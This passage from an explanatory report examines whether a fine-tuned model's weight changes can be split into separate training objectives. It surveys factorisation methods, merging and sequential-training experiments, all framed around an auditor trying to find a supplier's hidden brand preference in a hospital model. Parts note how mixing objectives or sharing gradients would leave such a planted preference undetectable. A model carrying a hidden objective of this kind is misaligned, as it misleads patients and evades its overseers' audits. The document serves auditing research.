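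[1, 0; 0, 0] + [0.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64] = [1.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64]

The singular values of the sum are 1.6 and 0.4. The larger component points along (0.894, 0.447), which has a cosine of 0.894 with both objectives, so it is an equal blend of the two. The smaller component points along the difference between them. An auditor who kept only the larger component to isolate the main objective would still have a mixture of both.

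SVD recovers the objectives reliably only if they are orthogonal and differ in strength. If the two directions in the example were at right angles, both singular values would be 1. Any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane would then give an equally valid SVD, including pairs that blend the objectives evenly.

A large difference in strength helps even when the updates aren't orthogonal, but it mostly helps recover the stronger objective. If the first update in the example had a strength of 10, the top part would have a cosine of 0.999 with it. The second part, which SVD makes perpendicular to the top part, would have a cosine of only 0.77 with the weaker objective. This is a problem for the hospital's auditor because the supplier's brand preference may well be much weaker than the medical training.

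A different assumption is that a network uses only a few of its parts on any one input. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) use three criteria to choose among the many possible splits of a network's weights. The parts must add up to the original weights, as few of them as possible should be needed for any input, and each should be simple (roughly, low in rank). In three toy networks whose mechanisms the team already knew, the method recovered those mechanisms with a small error, even when the mechanisms shared neurons.

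Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a later version to a small language model with 67 million weights. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the method split about 28 million of those weights into 38,912 rank-one pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues compare the method to an SVD that allows more pieces than the rank of the matrix and takes into account how each piece affects the model's output. The split is still approximate. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to remove pieces that the method had marked as unimportant for an input. The KL divergence from the original output (0 means no change) was 0.83 after about 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. They don't expect complete robustness to such searches, but they think much better results are possible.

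They mention splitting the weight difference from a fine-tune as future work. The assumption would suit objectives that act on different inputs. In the hospital's model, the medical and politeness objectives both act on nearly every patient question, so a method that looks for parts used together may combine them into one. To separate them, the auditor would need inputs that require only one of them, such as a rude email to rewrite.

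### Many models or many contexts

Several fine-tunes, each trained on a different mixture of the same objectives, give an auditor more information than a single one. If the auditor knows the proportions, the arithmetic is simple. For example, if one model's weight difference is τ(A) + τ(B) and another's is τ(A) + 2τ(B), subtracting the first from the second gives τ(B).

Usually the proportions are unknown too. If the columns of a matrix X are the weight differences of all the models, then X = TC, where the columns of T are the task vectors and C contains the proportions. But X also equals (TR)(R⁻¹C) for any invertible R, which is the same ambiguity as for a single adapter. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) explains that each factorisation method adds constraints that rule out most choices of R.

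| Method | What it assumes | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value decomposition | The task vectors are orthogonal, so are the patterns of proportions, and no two parts are equally strong | Sign |
| Independent component analysis | The parts are statistically independent and at most one is Gaussian | Order, scale and sign |
| Non-negative factorisation | No entry in either factor is negative, and the mixtures are varied enough | Order and scale |
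| Sparse dictionary | Each model contains only a few of the parts, and the auditor has many different combinations | Order, scale and sign |

Independent component analysis is the classic way to separate voices recorded by several microphones. Applied to weights, it treats each model as a microphone and each weight as one moment in the recording. It assumes the objectives' updates are independent, so how far the medical objective moved a weight gives no information about how far the brand objective moved it. This assumption can't hold exactly for fine-tunes like the specialist models above, because independent vectors with an average entry of zero would have cosines at the chance level, far below 0.06. Even vectors at right angles can be dependent, for example if both objectives mostly move the same weights but in unrelated directions.

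*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) gives a geometric reason for the condition about Gaussian parts, those whose values follow a bell curve. Plotted against each other, independent Gaussian values of equal variance form a round cloud. Rotating the cloud doesn't change it, so the original axes can't be recovered from the data. Other shapes, such as a square or a star, have recognisable axes. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes that the problem can also be avoided if the parts' statistics change or if each part's values are correlated over time.

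When there are fewer models than objectives, separation is harder, but some information may still be recoverable. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) studies when the mixing proportions can be recovered. In those cases, the auditor would know the proportions for each model but not the task vectors, because there would still be fewer equations than unknowns for every weight.

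Non-negative factorisation suits quantities that can't cancel, such as the amounts of soil and vegetation in one pixel of a satellite image. Weight changes can be positive or negative, so the usual form of the method doesn't apply. The proportions of objectives are more plausibly non-negative, and Fu and colleagues note that many uniqueness results carry over when only one of the two factors is non-negative.

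If the proportions of three objectives also sum to one, every weight difference lies inside a triangle whose corners are the three task vectors. The auditor sees the points but not the triangle, and many triangles can enclose the same points. The simplest condition that identifies the triangle is separability, which requires a point exactly at each corner. The collection must therefore already contain, for each objective, an unlabeled model trained on that objective alone. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) calls separability of both factors a strong condition that most data sets fail. A weaker condition requires the points to be spread widely enough to surround the circle that just touches all three sides. Every side must then have points on it, and a point on the side opposite the brand corner is a model trained without the brand objective. The weaker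 condition therefore fails too if the supplier puts the brand objective into every model it sells.

When such conditions fail, the recovered parts are still mixtures, but they can look reasonable. In an example from Fu and colleagues, two methods sorted 1,683 news articles into five topics. The method with a uniqueness guarantee produced clean lists of words for a White House scandal, a car workers' strike, a space shuttle mission, a basketball final and a school shooting. The method without one scattered words about the scandal over several topics and put the strike and the shooting together. A reader can spot this mistake from the words, but nobody could spot a similar one in lists of billions of weight changes.

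An auditor can sometimes use one model instead of many by comparing its outputs across many contexts. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) apply non-negative factorisation to changes in word scores, assuming that different effects of fine-tuning vary in strength from context to context. However, this splits the change in the model's function, not the change in its weights.

Sparse dictionaries rely on each model containing only a few objectives out of a longer list. The name comes from treating the task vectors as dictionary entries, of which each model uses only some. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) proves that if each sample combines k of m entries, then

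N = m(k − 1) · C(m, k) + m

suitably varied samples are enough to determine the dictionary, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries out of m. The error grows only in proportion to the noise. For three objectives with two in each model, N is 12. For ten objectives with two in each model it is 460, and for twenty with three in each it is 45,620. An earlier theorem, in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011), used 4,050 samples for the case of ten and two. These numbers are sufficient and not necessarily required, but an auditor will rarely have even a few dozen fine-tunes from one supplier.

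The sparsity assumption can also favour a wrong answer. Suppose one model was trained on medicine and politeness, and another on the brand and politeness. The true description uses two parts for each model. A dictionary with the entries "polite medicine" and "polite brand" needs only one part for each, so it is sparser. And if two objectives appear in the same ratio in every model, any other split of their combined vector fits the data just as well.

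In *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained sparse dictionaries on real task vectors. They argue that orthogonal splits fail when the updates of different tasks overlap, and they report that using dictionary entries to merge the updates produces better combined models. They judged the dictionary by how well those models performed, so it is unknown whether its entries correspond to training objectives.

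The auditor can subtract an objective from the hospital's model despite the remaining ambiguities of scale and sign. If a method returns −2τ(brand) instead of τ(brand), it also returns −½ times the true proportion for every model, so the product of the two, which is what the auditor subtracts, is still correct. However, the auditor can't compare amounts between objectives, for instance to say that the supplier trained twice as hard for the brand as for politeness. The order of the parts is also ambiguous, so the auditor can't tell from even a perfect factorisation which part is the brand.

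### Objectives that leave the same weights

Training changes the weights only through gradients. If two objectives produce the same gradient at every step, training on either one with the same starting point, data order and optimiser settings gives identical weights. Using more reference updates, more models or a better factorisation can't separate the two objectives, because the resulting weights don't differ.

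This can happen with objectives that matter to the hospital. Suppose one supplier wants to promote the company's painkiller and another wants the model to follow the guideline that lists that painkiller first. If both write the same training answers, and those answers name the painkiller in every relevant case, they are minimising the same loss on the same examples and would deliver identical files.

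A similar result holds for inferring a reward function, the score a learner tries to maximise, from behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with infinite data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes which rewards remain indistinguishable under different models of how a learner acts. Those results concern behaviour, and weights often contain more information than behaviour. In the case of the two suppliers, though, the weights are the same too, so they don't help.

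The auditor can still give the hospital's model a new guideline that lists a competitor's painkiller first and see which drug it recommends. The result predicts what patients will be told when the guideline changes, but it would be the same for both suppliers' models.

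## Experiments that compare joint training with the sum of separate trainings

In *Audio-R1*, Jeong, Ravanelli and colleagues (2026) tested additivity directly by comparing the weights from joint and separate training of Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts sound as well as text.

### Three audio tasks, apart and together

Jeong and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each question several times and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The model learned to identify which of two clips was an exact copy of a third, choose the segment that filled a gap in a recording, and put three shuffled segments back in order. Every run started from the same base model and trained LoRA adapters.

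The three single-task updates were only weakly aligned with one another, while the joint update was more closely aligned with each of them. In length, the joint update fell between the longest single update and the sum of all three:

max ‖τᵢ‖ < ‖Δ‖ < ‖τ₁ + τ₂ + τ₃‖

The right-hand inequality rules out the plain sum. The sum wasn't the natural prediction anyway, because each single-task run had as many steps as the whole joint run, which split its steps among three tasks. If every step on a task moved the weights the same way regardless of when it happened, the joint update would be a weighted average of the task vectors. The left-hand inequality rules that out too, because an average of vectors can't be longer than the longest of them.

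Joint training therefore moved the weights farther than the average of the changes from separate training, but less far than their sum. Diminishing returns would produce this pattern, because when a run makes most of its progress on a task early, the first third of the steps produces more than a third of the movement. The training logs fit this explanation. The algorithm samples eight answers to each question and updates the model using the differences between their rewards, so once all eight are correct, the question provides no further training signal for accuracy. This soon happened with nearly all the questions in the clip-matching task, on which the base model already scored 80.7%. On the ordering task, the model started close to chance and still gave a mixture of right and wrong answers late in the run. An objective's share of the training data is thus a poor guide to its share of the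 weight difference, which can change during training.

The joint update could still be a weighted sum of the task vectors with other weights, but the lengths and the alignment are not enough to determine whether it is. Suppose the three task vectors are orthogonal and have length one, so that their sum has length 1.73. A joint update of 0.7 times each vector is an exact weighted sum and has length 1.2. A joint update of 0.4 times each vector, plus a new component of length one orthogonal to all three, also has a length of about 1.2, but two thirds of its squared length comes from a direction absent from all the separate updates. Both joint updates satisfy the inequality, and both are more closely aligned with each task vector than the task vectors are with one another.

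One could tell these cases apart by fitting the three task vectors to the joint update by least squares and reporting how much of the update's squared length they explain. Jeong and colleagues don't report that share. Judging it would also require a second joint run with a different random seed, because two runs on the same data still end at different weights.

The accuracies show how much the tasks had in common despite their weakly aligned updates:

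| Training | Clip matching | Gap filling | Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 80.7% | 75.0% | 27.3% |
| Clip matching only | 95.7% | 84.7% | 32.5% |
| Gap filling only | 87.0% | 94.1% | 35.7% |
| Ordering only | 82.3% | 88.3% | 53.2% |
| All three | 97.6% | 96.4% | 59.7% |

Training on ordering alone raised gap filling by 13 points. Part of this gain may come from a small reward for the correct answer format, which all the runs shared, but the tasks also draw on similar listening skills. Splitting the joint update into three parts that each affect only one task would therefore not match what the separate runs learned. The joint model beat each single-task model on that model's own task, although it spent only part of its steps on each task.

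### Merged models as stand-ins for mixed training

Some developers would benefit if updates added up, because they want to find the mixture of datasets that produces the best model, and a full training run for every candidate mixture takes a lot of compute. It takes less compute to train one model on each dataset, average the weights in the proportions of a candidate mixture, and test the merged model. Experiments that check this shortcut compare scores rather than weights, but they cover far more mixtures than the audio experiment.

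Tao, Vinken and colleagues (2025), in *Merge to Mix*, tried every combination of seven image datasets on CLIP and of six language datasets on Llama 3 8B. They scored each model on tasks that had no dedicated training set in the mixture. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, studied mid-training, a stage between general pre-training and fine-tuning, with four kinds of data: mathematics, code, instruction examples and web text. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, used models with 1.7 billion weights and seven categories of data.

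| Study | Separate training | Comparison runs on mixed data | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues, images | 7 datasets per target task, 10 epochs each | 120 mixtures for each of 8 target tasks | 0.78 (Pearson) |
| Tao and colleagues, language | 6 datasets, 1 epoch each | 57 mixtures, scored on 9 skills | 0.57 (Pearson) |
| Wang and colleagues, *MergeMix* | 4 domains, 5 billion tokens each | 12 mixtures, 200 billion tokens each | 0.92 (Spearman) |
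| Li and colleagues | 7 categories, 30 billion tokens each | 96 mixtures, 50 billion tokens each | 0.81 (Spearman) |

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation measures only whether they put the mixtures in the same order.

The agreement is weaker in cases that matter for choosing a mixture. Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.81 across all mixtures but 0.59 among the best quarter, where the correlation for general language benchmarks was zero. In *MergeMix*, the correlation ranged from 0.98 for knowledge questions to 0.72 for language understanding. With only twelve runs, a 95% interval around 0.72 is roughly 0.2 to 0.9.

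Some of the agreement also depends on how the developers trained the separate models. Li and colleagues used the same general text for half of each model's training data. Without that shared half, the average correlation dropped from 0.79 to 0.65. The shared text keeps the models similar, which helps with merging but makes the experiment a less demanding test of whether unrelated updates add up.

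### Why the same ranking doesn't mean the same weights

Merged models and models trained on the same mixture can differ greatly in accuracy even when their rankings agree. Tao and colleagues selected a mixture of other image datasets for recognising car models, a task on which CLIP scored 59.6% before fine-tuning. The merged model scored 57.8%, while the model trained on the mixture scored 42.8%. One likely reason is that averaging nearly orthogonal updates produces a shorter update, which keeps the merged model closer to the original. Tao and colleagues do not identify the cause, but they note that their method needs only a positive correlation between merged and trained models' scores, and that the known conditions under which merging reproduces joint training are restrictive.

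In *MergeMix*, Wang and colleagues compared merging with mixed training at nine ratios of mathematics to code, with 25 billion tokens in every run. As the ratio changed, the scores from the two methods rose and fell together, with a fairly constant gap between them. The merged models' scores changed more smoothly, which Wang and colleagues attribute to averaging out the random fluctuations of individual runs. They say that the method predicts the ranking of mixtures but not their absolute scores.

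Li and colleagues measured how the gap in scores grows with training. They trained one model on mathematics and one on code, merged them at four ratios, and compared each merged model with one trained directly on data in the same ratio. After 2 billion tokens the merged models scored about as well as the directly trained ones. After 50 billion tokens they reached, on average, 79% of the directly trained models' mathematics scores and 75% of their code scores. The scores at 50 billion tokens were:

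| Mathematics / code | Mathematics, merged | Mathematics, joint | Code, merged | Code, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 80% | 8.5 | 11.8 | 33.2 | 33.0 |
| 40% / 60% | 11.9 | 17.4 | 25.5 | 33.1 |
| 60% / 40% | 15.7 | 19.7 | 21.0 | 30.7 |
| 80% / 20% | 20.9 | 22.1 | 14.3 | 27.4 |

Ranking the four ratios by mathematics score gives the same order for the merged and joint models, a Spearman correlation of 1, although one merged score is almost a third lower than its joint counterpart. In code, only the two best ratios swap places, which gives a correlation of 0.8. Any two methods whose mathematics scores rise with the share of mathematics data would produce the same mathematics ranking, whatever their weights. Each benchmark score reduces billions of weights to one number, and the ranking ignores how far apart the scores are.

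Each of the twelve long runs in *MergeMix* used 200 billion tokens, forty times as many as each separate model. The merged weights would therefore be unlikely to match those from the long runs, but the rankings still agreed closely.

The table also shows that when code fell from 80% to 20% of the data, the jointly trained models lost only about a sixth of their code score, while the merged models lost more than half. With joint training, a small share of the data was enough to teach most of the skill. Brand answers could similarly make up a small part of the hospital model's training data and still produce a strong preference. An auditor who estimated the hidden brand objective's contribution from its share of the data would then underestimate it.

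The mathematics of averaging suggests why joint training retains more of each skill. Working to second order, as in the earlier theory, Wang and colleagues derive the gap between mixed training and merging. For two datasets with shares λ and 1 − λ, after T steps of size η, it simplifies to

Δ(joint) − Δ(merged) ≈ −½ (ηT)² λ(1 − λ) (H₁ − H₂)(g₁ − g₂)

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients at the base model and H₁ and H₂ the curvatures. The gap vanishes if the datasets have the same curvature or the same gradient, and for a given pair of datasets it is largest when they are mixed evenly. In the earlier one-weight example, the average of the separate results is 1.5, much closer to the joint result of 1.75 than their sum is. Comparing a joint update with an average is thus a gentler test than comparing it with a sum.

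Wang and colleagues argue that the gap is small in practice because each dataset's curvature responds less to the other datasets' gradients than to its own. This argument covers only half of the terms in the multiplied-out formula. The other half, H₁g₁ and H₂g₂, apply each dataset's curvature to its own gradient, and they remain no matter how weakly the datasets interact. They correspond to the diminishing returns seen in the audio experiment. Learning slows more in a model trained on code for the whole run than in one trained on code for a fifth of it, so a fifth of the first model's update is smaller than what code contributes to the second's.

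The results at 2 billion tokens are more relevant to ordinary fine-tuning than those at 50 billion, since many fine-tunes use less data than that. By Li and colleagues' measure, the total change in the weights at 2 billion tokens was 3.1% of the combined size of the old and new weights, compared with 10.5% at the end. But even near-perfect agreement in scores after a short run doesn't show that the weights agree.

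### One objective after another

Many developers train on one objective at a time. *ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *MergeMix*, used reinforcement learning to train the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B-Base in four successive stages: mathematics, answering questions with a search engine, customer service for an online shop, and following precise instructions. Before the search and customer-service stages, the team also trained the model to imitate example conversations, to teach it to call the necessary tools.

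The weight differences at the end of each stage are measured from the base model, so each later one contains all the earlier ones. Three training steps of equal length at right angles to one another would produce cumulative differences with cosines between 0.58 and 0.82, even though the steps had no direction in common. The measured difference after customer service has a cosine of 0.57 with the one after search and 0.98 with the one after instruction training. The team warns against reading the high values as evidence that the tasks are similar.

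The team isolated the weight changes that reinforcement learning had added in each domain, and no two of these increments had a cosine above 0.004 in absolute value. Even a cosine this small may be well above chance. For 8 billion independent weight changes of similar size, 0.004 would be more than 300 times the chance level given earlier. The chance level is higher if a few weights account for most of the change, and it would reach 0.004 if the changes were as concentrated as a change spread evenly over only about 60,000 weights. Repeatedly flipping the signs of one increment's entries at random and recalculating the cosine would give the chance level for these particular updates.

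The figure also seems to leave out most of the weight change. If every complete stage had moved the weights at right angles to all earlier stages, the cumulative cosines would multiply. The cosine is 0.22 between mathematics and search and 0.57 between search and customer service, so it should be about 0.13 between mathematics and customer service, but it is 0.08. Some complete stages must therefore have overlapped with earlier ones or partly reversed them. This probably came from the imitation training, which changed the weights three to seven times as much as reinforcement learning typically did. Even for unrelated tasks, the cosine between imitation training updates was 0.05.

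Customer-service training badly damaged the earlier skills. Accuracy fell from 45.2% to 14.6% on a search benchmark and from 23.3% to 6.0% on competition mathematics. The team also tested which tokens later checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) preferred in text that the mathematics checkpoint had written, which can help identify the step responsible. Where the mathematics checkpoint had been unsure of the next token in its competition solutions, the search checkpoint still preferred the same token 73.8% of the time. That figure fell to 67.2% after the imitation training for customer service and stayed there through the reinforcement learning that followed. The imitation step is therefore the most likely cause of the lost skills, although agreement on tokens is only indirect evidence about accuracy.

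If updates simply added up, the order of training wouldn't matter, and training on tasks in turn would end where joint training does. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, compared the two on small language models with LoRA adapters and pairs of simple digit tasks, such as sorting a sequence or reversing it. They recorded how often the model solved the task it was worse at:

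| Schedule | DistilGPT-2 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| First task, then second | 0.0% | 6.8% |
| Second task, then first | 20.8% | 1.8% |
| Both tasks in one data mixture | 40.6% | 83.6% |
| Alternating between tasks | 67.7% | 77.9% |

Alternating between the tasks worked far better than finishing one before starting the other, so the damage came from training on one task for a long time without interruption. During that time, no training on the other task corrects the weights when they move to values that don't work for it. The experiments used tiny models and two pairs of artificial tasks, with three runs each, but the differences were large.

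This damage can occur even when tasks overlap little. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko compared the main gradient directions of four digit tasks in an even smaller model. Continued training on one task lowered accuracy on the worst-affected other task by 56 to 95 percentage points, even for pairs whose gradient directions overlapped by less than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The small cosines in *ACLArena* likewise don't guarantee that one stage leaves another's skill intact.

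### What checkpoints tell an auditor

A developer who trains in stages usually has a checkpoint from the end of each one. With these, the weight difference splits exactly:

Δ = (θ₁ − θ₀) + (θ₂ − θ₁) + (θ₃ − θ₂)

Here θ₀ is the base model and θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are the models after each stage. The intermediate weights cancel, so the equation holds for any optimiser and any length of training. Having the intermediate checkpoints also removes the ambiguity of knowing only the total change. If the supplier trained the hospital's model first on medicine, then on politeness and then on the brand, an auditor with both intermediate checkpoints could subtract θ₂ from θ₃ to get the brand stage's change. The auditor could also ask every checkpoint for prescriptions to find out when the preference for the company's painkiller appeared, which they couldn't learn from the final model alone.

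Each stage starts from weights that earlier stages have already changed, so its weight change differs from the task vector that separate training would have produced. In *ACLArena*, Wang and colleagues applied the same imitation training to the base model and to the model that had finished all four stages. The two updates had a cosine of 0.77, which gives some idea of the difference. This is far above the 0.05 for unrelated tasks, but about 40% of one update's squared length still lies outside the direction of the other.

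A later stage can also restore or undo an earlier stage's effects. In *ACLArena*, the final training on instructions raised search accuracy from 14.6% back to 33.5%, although that stage didn't train the model to search. If an auditor labelled that stage's weight change "instruction following" and subtracted it, the model would probably lose some of the recovered search skill. Removing a middle stage's change is riskier, because the later training has adapted to its effects.

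Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko let small language models forget a task and then retrained them on both tasks for 50 steps. The directions of the first ten steps accounted for about 77% of the squared length of the whole recovery. If all fifty steps had been equally long and at right angles to one another, the figure would have been 20%. The main gradient directions for the forgotten task, measured just before retraining, accounted for only about 15%. An auditor who wants to know where a stage was heading would therefore learn more from a few early checkpoints than from gradients calculated at its start.

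If the supplier trained on all the objectives at once, every checkpoint contains a mixture of them. The proportions may still vary over time, as they probably did in *Audio-R1* when the clip-matching task ran out of useful questions before the ordering task. In principle, an auditor could treat the changes between successive checkpoints as different mixtures of the same objectives and apply the factorisation methods described earlier. But those methods assume that each objective keeps a fixed direction, and in the smallest model that Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko studied, the overlap between a task's main gradient directions and its initial ones fell from 1 to between 0.12 and 0.17 within a hundred steps.

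The supplier also decides where one stage ends and the next begins. If it mixes the brand answers into the medical data, the weight change from the medical stage reflects both objectives, and subtracting checkpoints can't separate them.

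## Merging experiments: what adding task vectors preserves and what it damages

The supplier could have built the hospital's model by fine-tuning one copy of the base model on medicine, one on politeness and one on the brand, then adding the three task vectors to the base model, instead of training on several objectives at once. The weight difference would then be an exact sum of known parts, but it would still be unclear how well the finished model did each job. Merging experiments measure this.

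### Adding, subtracting and combining

Ilharco and colleagues introduced this arithmetic. Their merged model has the weights

θ(merged) = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …)

where they chose the coefficient λ by testing several values on held-out examples. They added task vectors from eight image-classification tasks, using versions of CLIP. Merges of two tasks reached, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate models. The best merge of all eight reached 91.2%.

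Raising the learning rate lowered the accuracy of both the separate and the merged models, but the merged models' accuracy fell faster. Long training was unnecessary because task vectors settled into their final direction early. Vectors taken after a few hundred steps merged about as well as vectors taken at the end of training.

Subtracting a task vector is a simple way to remove an objective. Ilharco and colleagues subtracted the task vector for toxic comments from GPT-2 Large, and the share of toxic text fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. The model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Training the model directly to do worse on toxic comments eliminated toxic text but raised perplexity above ten billion, which means the model no longer produced usable language.

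Subtraction was similarly selective in the largest CLIP model. When the team subtracted each task's vector, average accuracy on the eight tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random change of the same size lowered ImageNet accuracy just as much but left average accuracy on the target tasks at 60.9%.

These experiments subtracted a vector from the base model, which already had some of the unwanted behaviour. The hospital would need to subtract the brand vector from a model that was also trained on other things, without losing what the model learned from them. It would first have to obtain that vector, then find a coefficient that removes the preference without making the model averse to the company's products.

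Another experiment bears on the difference between an objective and a topic. Ilharco and colleagues wanted a model that could tell positive from negative reviews on Yelp, but used labelled reviews only from Amazon. They also trained models simply to predict the text of each site's reviews, and combined the results:

τ(Yelp, sentiment) ≈ τ(Amazon, sentiment) + τ(Yelp, text) − τ(Amazon, text)

If the formula works, the difference between the two text vectors captures the change of topic, and the Amazon sentiment vector supplies the objective. In the smallest language model, accuracy on Yelp rose from 88.6% with the Amazon model to 89.9%, about half the way to the 91.1% of a model trained on labelled Yelp reviews. In the largest, it rose only from 95.0% to 95.1%, compared with 95.5% for the model trained on Yelp labels. Topic and objective were therefore partly separable here, although the team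 used a separate training run for each vector and tuned two coefficients.

### Inside a merged network

One explanation for why addition works concerns a network's features, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, compared the features of merged models with those of the models that went into them. (This is a different team from the one behind *On Task Vectors and Gradients*.) They found that averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models approximately averages their features, at every layer:

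f(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) ≈ αf(θ₁) + (1 − α)f(θ₂)

They call this cross-task linearity. For the sum of two task vectors it gives

f(θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂)) ≈ ½f(θ₀ + 2λτ₁) + ½f(θ₀ + 2λτ₂)

The merged features closely matched the prediction in both direction and length. To check that averaged features are useful, Zhou and colleagues computed the average at one layer and passed it through the remaining layers of the base model. The resulting model could do both tasks, while using features from a single fine-tuned model allowed it to do only one task.

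Cross-task linearity seems to come from pre-training. In small image networks, it held more accurately after longer pre-training and when the fine-tuning data resembled the pre-training data. The similarity of the two fine-tuning tasks hardly mattered. Cross-task linearity implies that the merged model's output is roughly a sum of one function per task vector. Weight disentanglement requires such a sum too, but it also requires each function to act only on its own task's inputs, which cross-task linearity doesn't imply.

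Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, tested whether departures from this linearity are what makes merges fail. Zhu fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B separately on six tasks, including code and safety, and ran each prompt through four models: the base model, one with task vector A, one with B and one with both. If h stands for the features at some layer, the part that doesn't add up is

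I = h(A and B) − h(A) − h(B) + h(base)

This cross-term was small, and the cosines for cross-task linearity were between 0.93 and 0.98. Zhu then subtracted the cross-term from the features as the merged model ran. In merges whose performance had collapsed, removing all of it recovered none of the lost performance. The collapse came from the separate task vectors' changes, which added up almost as expected.

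So a merge can be nearly additive and still perform badly, as the overshooting sum did in the earlier one-weight example.

Measured additivity also depends on the prompt format. Putting the same prompts into an instruction template made the measured interaction in the outputs about twenty times smaller with two merged tasks, but larger with six. An auditor who tested a merge with only one prompt format could easily misjudge how much its parts interact.

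### How much performance a merge loses

In *Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model*, Jung, Kim and colleagues merged up to thirty image-classification models, which they call experts, each fine-tuned separately from the small CLIP model ViT-B/32. The table gives average accuracies, and its last column gives the share of the experts' improvement over the base model that remained after merging.

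| Tasks | Base model | Separate experts | Merged by task arithmetic | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48.3% | 92.9% | 70.6% | 50% |
| 14 | 57.2% | 90.9% | 65.3% | 24% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 91.4% | 60.5% | 12% |
| 30 | 55.5% | 93.1% | 58.0% | 7% |

Papers on merging usually report the merged model's accuracy as a percentage of the experts' accuracy. For twenty tasks this comes to 67%, but the base model, with no task vectors, already reaches 61%, so merging adds only six percentage points. Larger models lose less. In ViT-L/14, merging kept about 65% of the fine-tuning improvement for eight tasks and 30% for twenty.

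A small part of the loss comes from the search for λ, which covered only multiples of 0.1. Plain averaging of twenty models, which corresponds to λ = 0.05, scored 61.0%, slightly better than the tuned merge.

The damage can be very uneven. When Jung and colleagues merged seven versions of the language model T5-large, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.0% on one question-answering test, QASC, but from 96.0% to 59.1% on another, WikiQA. A hospital that tested only its merged model's medical knowledge could miss a much larger loss in its other abilities.

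A merged model can score well even when its task vectors contribute nothing, so its score needs a baseline. Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard (2024), in *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models*, studied image models that need a separate output layer for each task. They trained these layers first, then fine-tuned the rest of each network and merged only that part. One merge reached 90.9% of the experts' accuracy, but the best coefficient for its task vectors was zero, so the merged network was just the pre-trained one with the separately trained output layers. In a comparable CLIP model, adding the task vectors raised accuracy from 86.3% to 89.8%.

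### Why merging does damage

Some damage can occur even if the task vectors are perfectly orthogonal. Lee, Jung and Baik (2025), in *Mitigating Parameter Interference in Model Merging via Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning*, treat merging as a disturbance to each expert. Going from the expert for task t to the merged model shifts the weights by

(λ − 1)τ(t) + λ × (the sum of all the other task vectors)

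Compared with a single task's expert, the merged model loses part of that task's update and gains part of every other task's. With eight orthogonal task vectors of length one and λ = 0.3, the merged model's distance from each expert is √(0.7² + 7 × 0.3²), or about 1.06. This is slightly farther than the base model, which is at distance 1. With twenty tasks, the merged model's distance rises to 1.48. A smaller λ shortens the distance but keeps less of each task's own update.

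The merged model can still beat the base model, because it has moved 30% of the way along each task's own vector and the other vectors may have little effect on that task. Their effect depends on how steeply the task's loss rises around the expert's weights. Lee and colleagues therefore fine-tune each model to have a low loss at its final weights and at nearby ones. Models trained this way interfered less with one another, and the merged models performed better.

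Ilharco and colleagues suggested that task vectors combine well because they are nearly orthogonal. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) gives a counterexample, in which a model trained to reason at length was merged with one trained to follow instructions. The main directions of their updates were nearly orthogonal, but the merged model could still fail to produce the marker that ends its reasoning and begins its answer. Such a format depends on a few tokens, and even a small change in their probabilities can break it.

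Adding task vectors causes a different kind of damage when their directions overlap, because the sum counts the shared change twice. Crisostomi measures this overlap between the singular vectors of different tasks' updates and reports that making those vectors orthogonal before adding them improves the merged model. The thesis also notes that interference has no settled formal definition, so any measure of it has to be checked against actual performance.

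Updates can also pull the same weight in opposite directions. If the medicine update raises a weight by 0.6 and the politeness update lowers it by 0.5, their sum raises it by 0.1, which may suit neither objective. Such conflicts are probably common. The specialist models in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* had changed largely the same weights, but in unrelated directions. *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026) attributes poor merges of small models to this kind of dense overlap. By contrast, it cites earlier work on very large models in which keeping only the largest 10%, or even 1%, of a task vector's entries could preserve performance on the task.

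Unequal lengths make it hard to choose one λ for every task. If the politeness vector is five times as long as the brand vector, a λ small enough to limit the disturbance from politeness may leave almost nothing of the brand. Zhu avoided this by scaling all task vectors to the same length before adding them. Length also matters when all the vectors are equally long. Song and Zheng give a standard bound for the average of two trained models, under which the loss exceeds the mean of the two models' losses by at most

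(L/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

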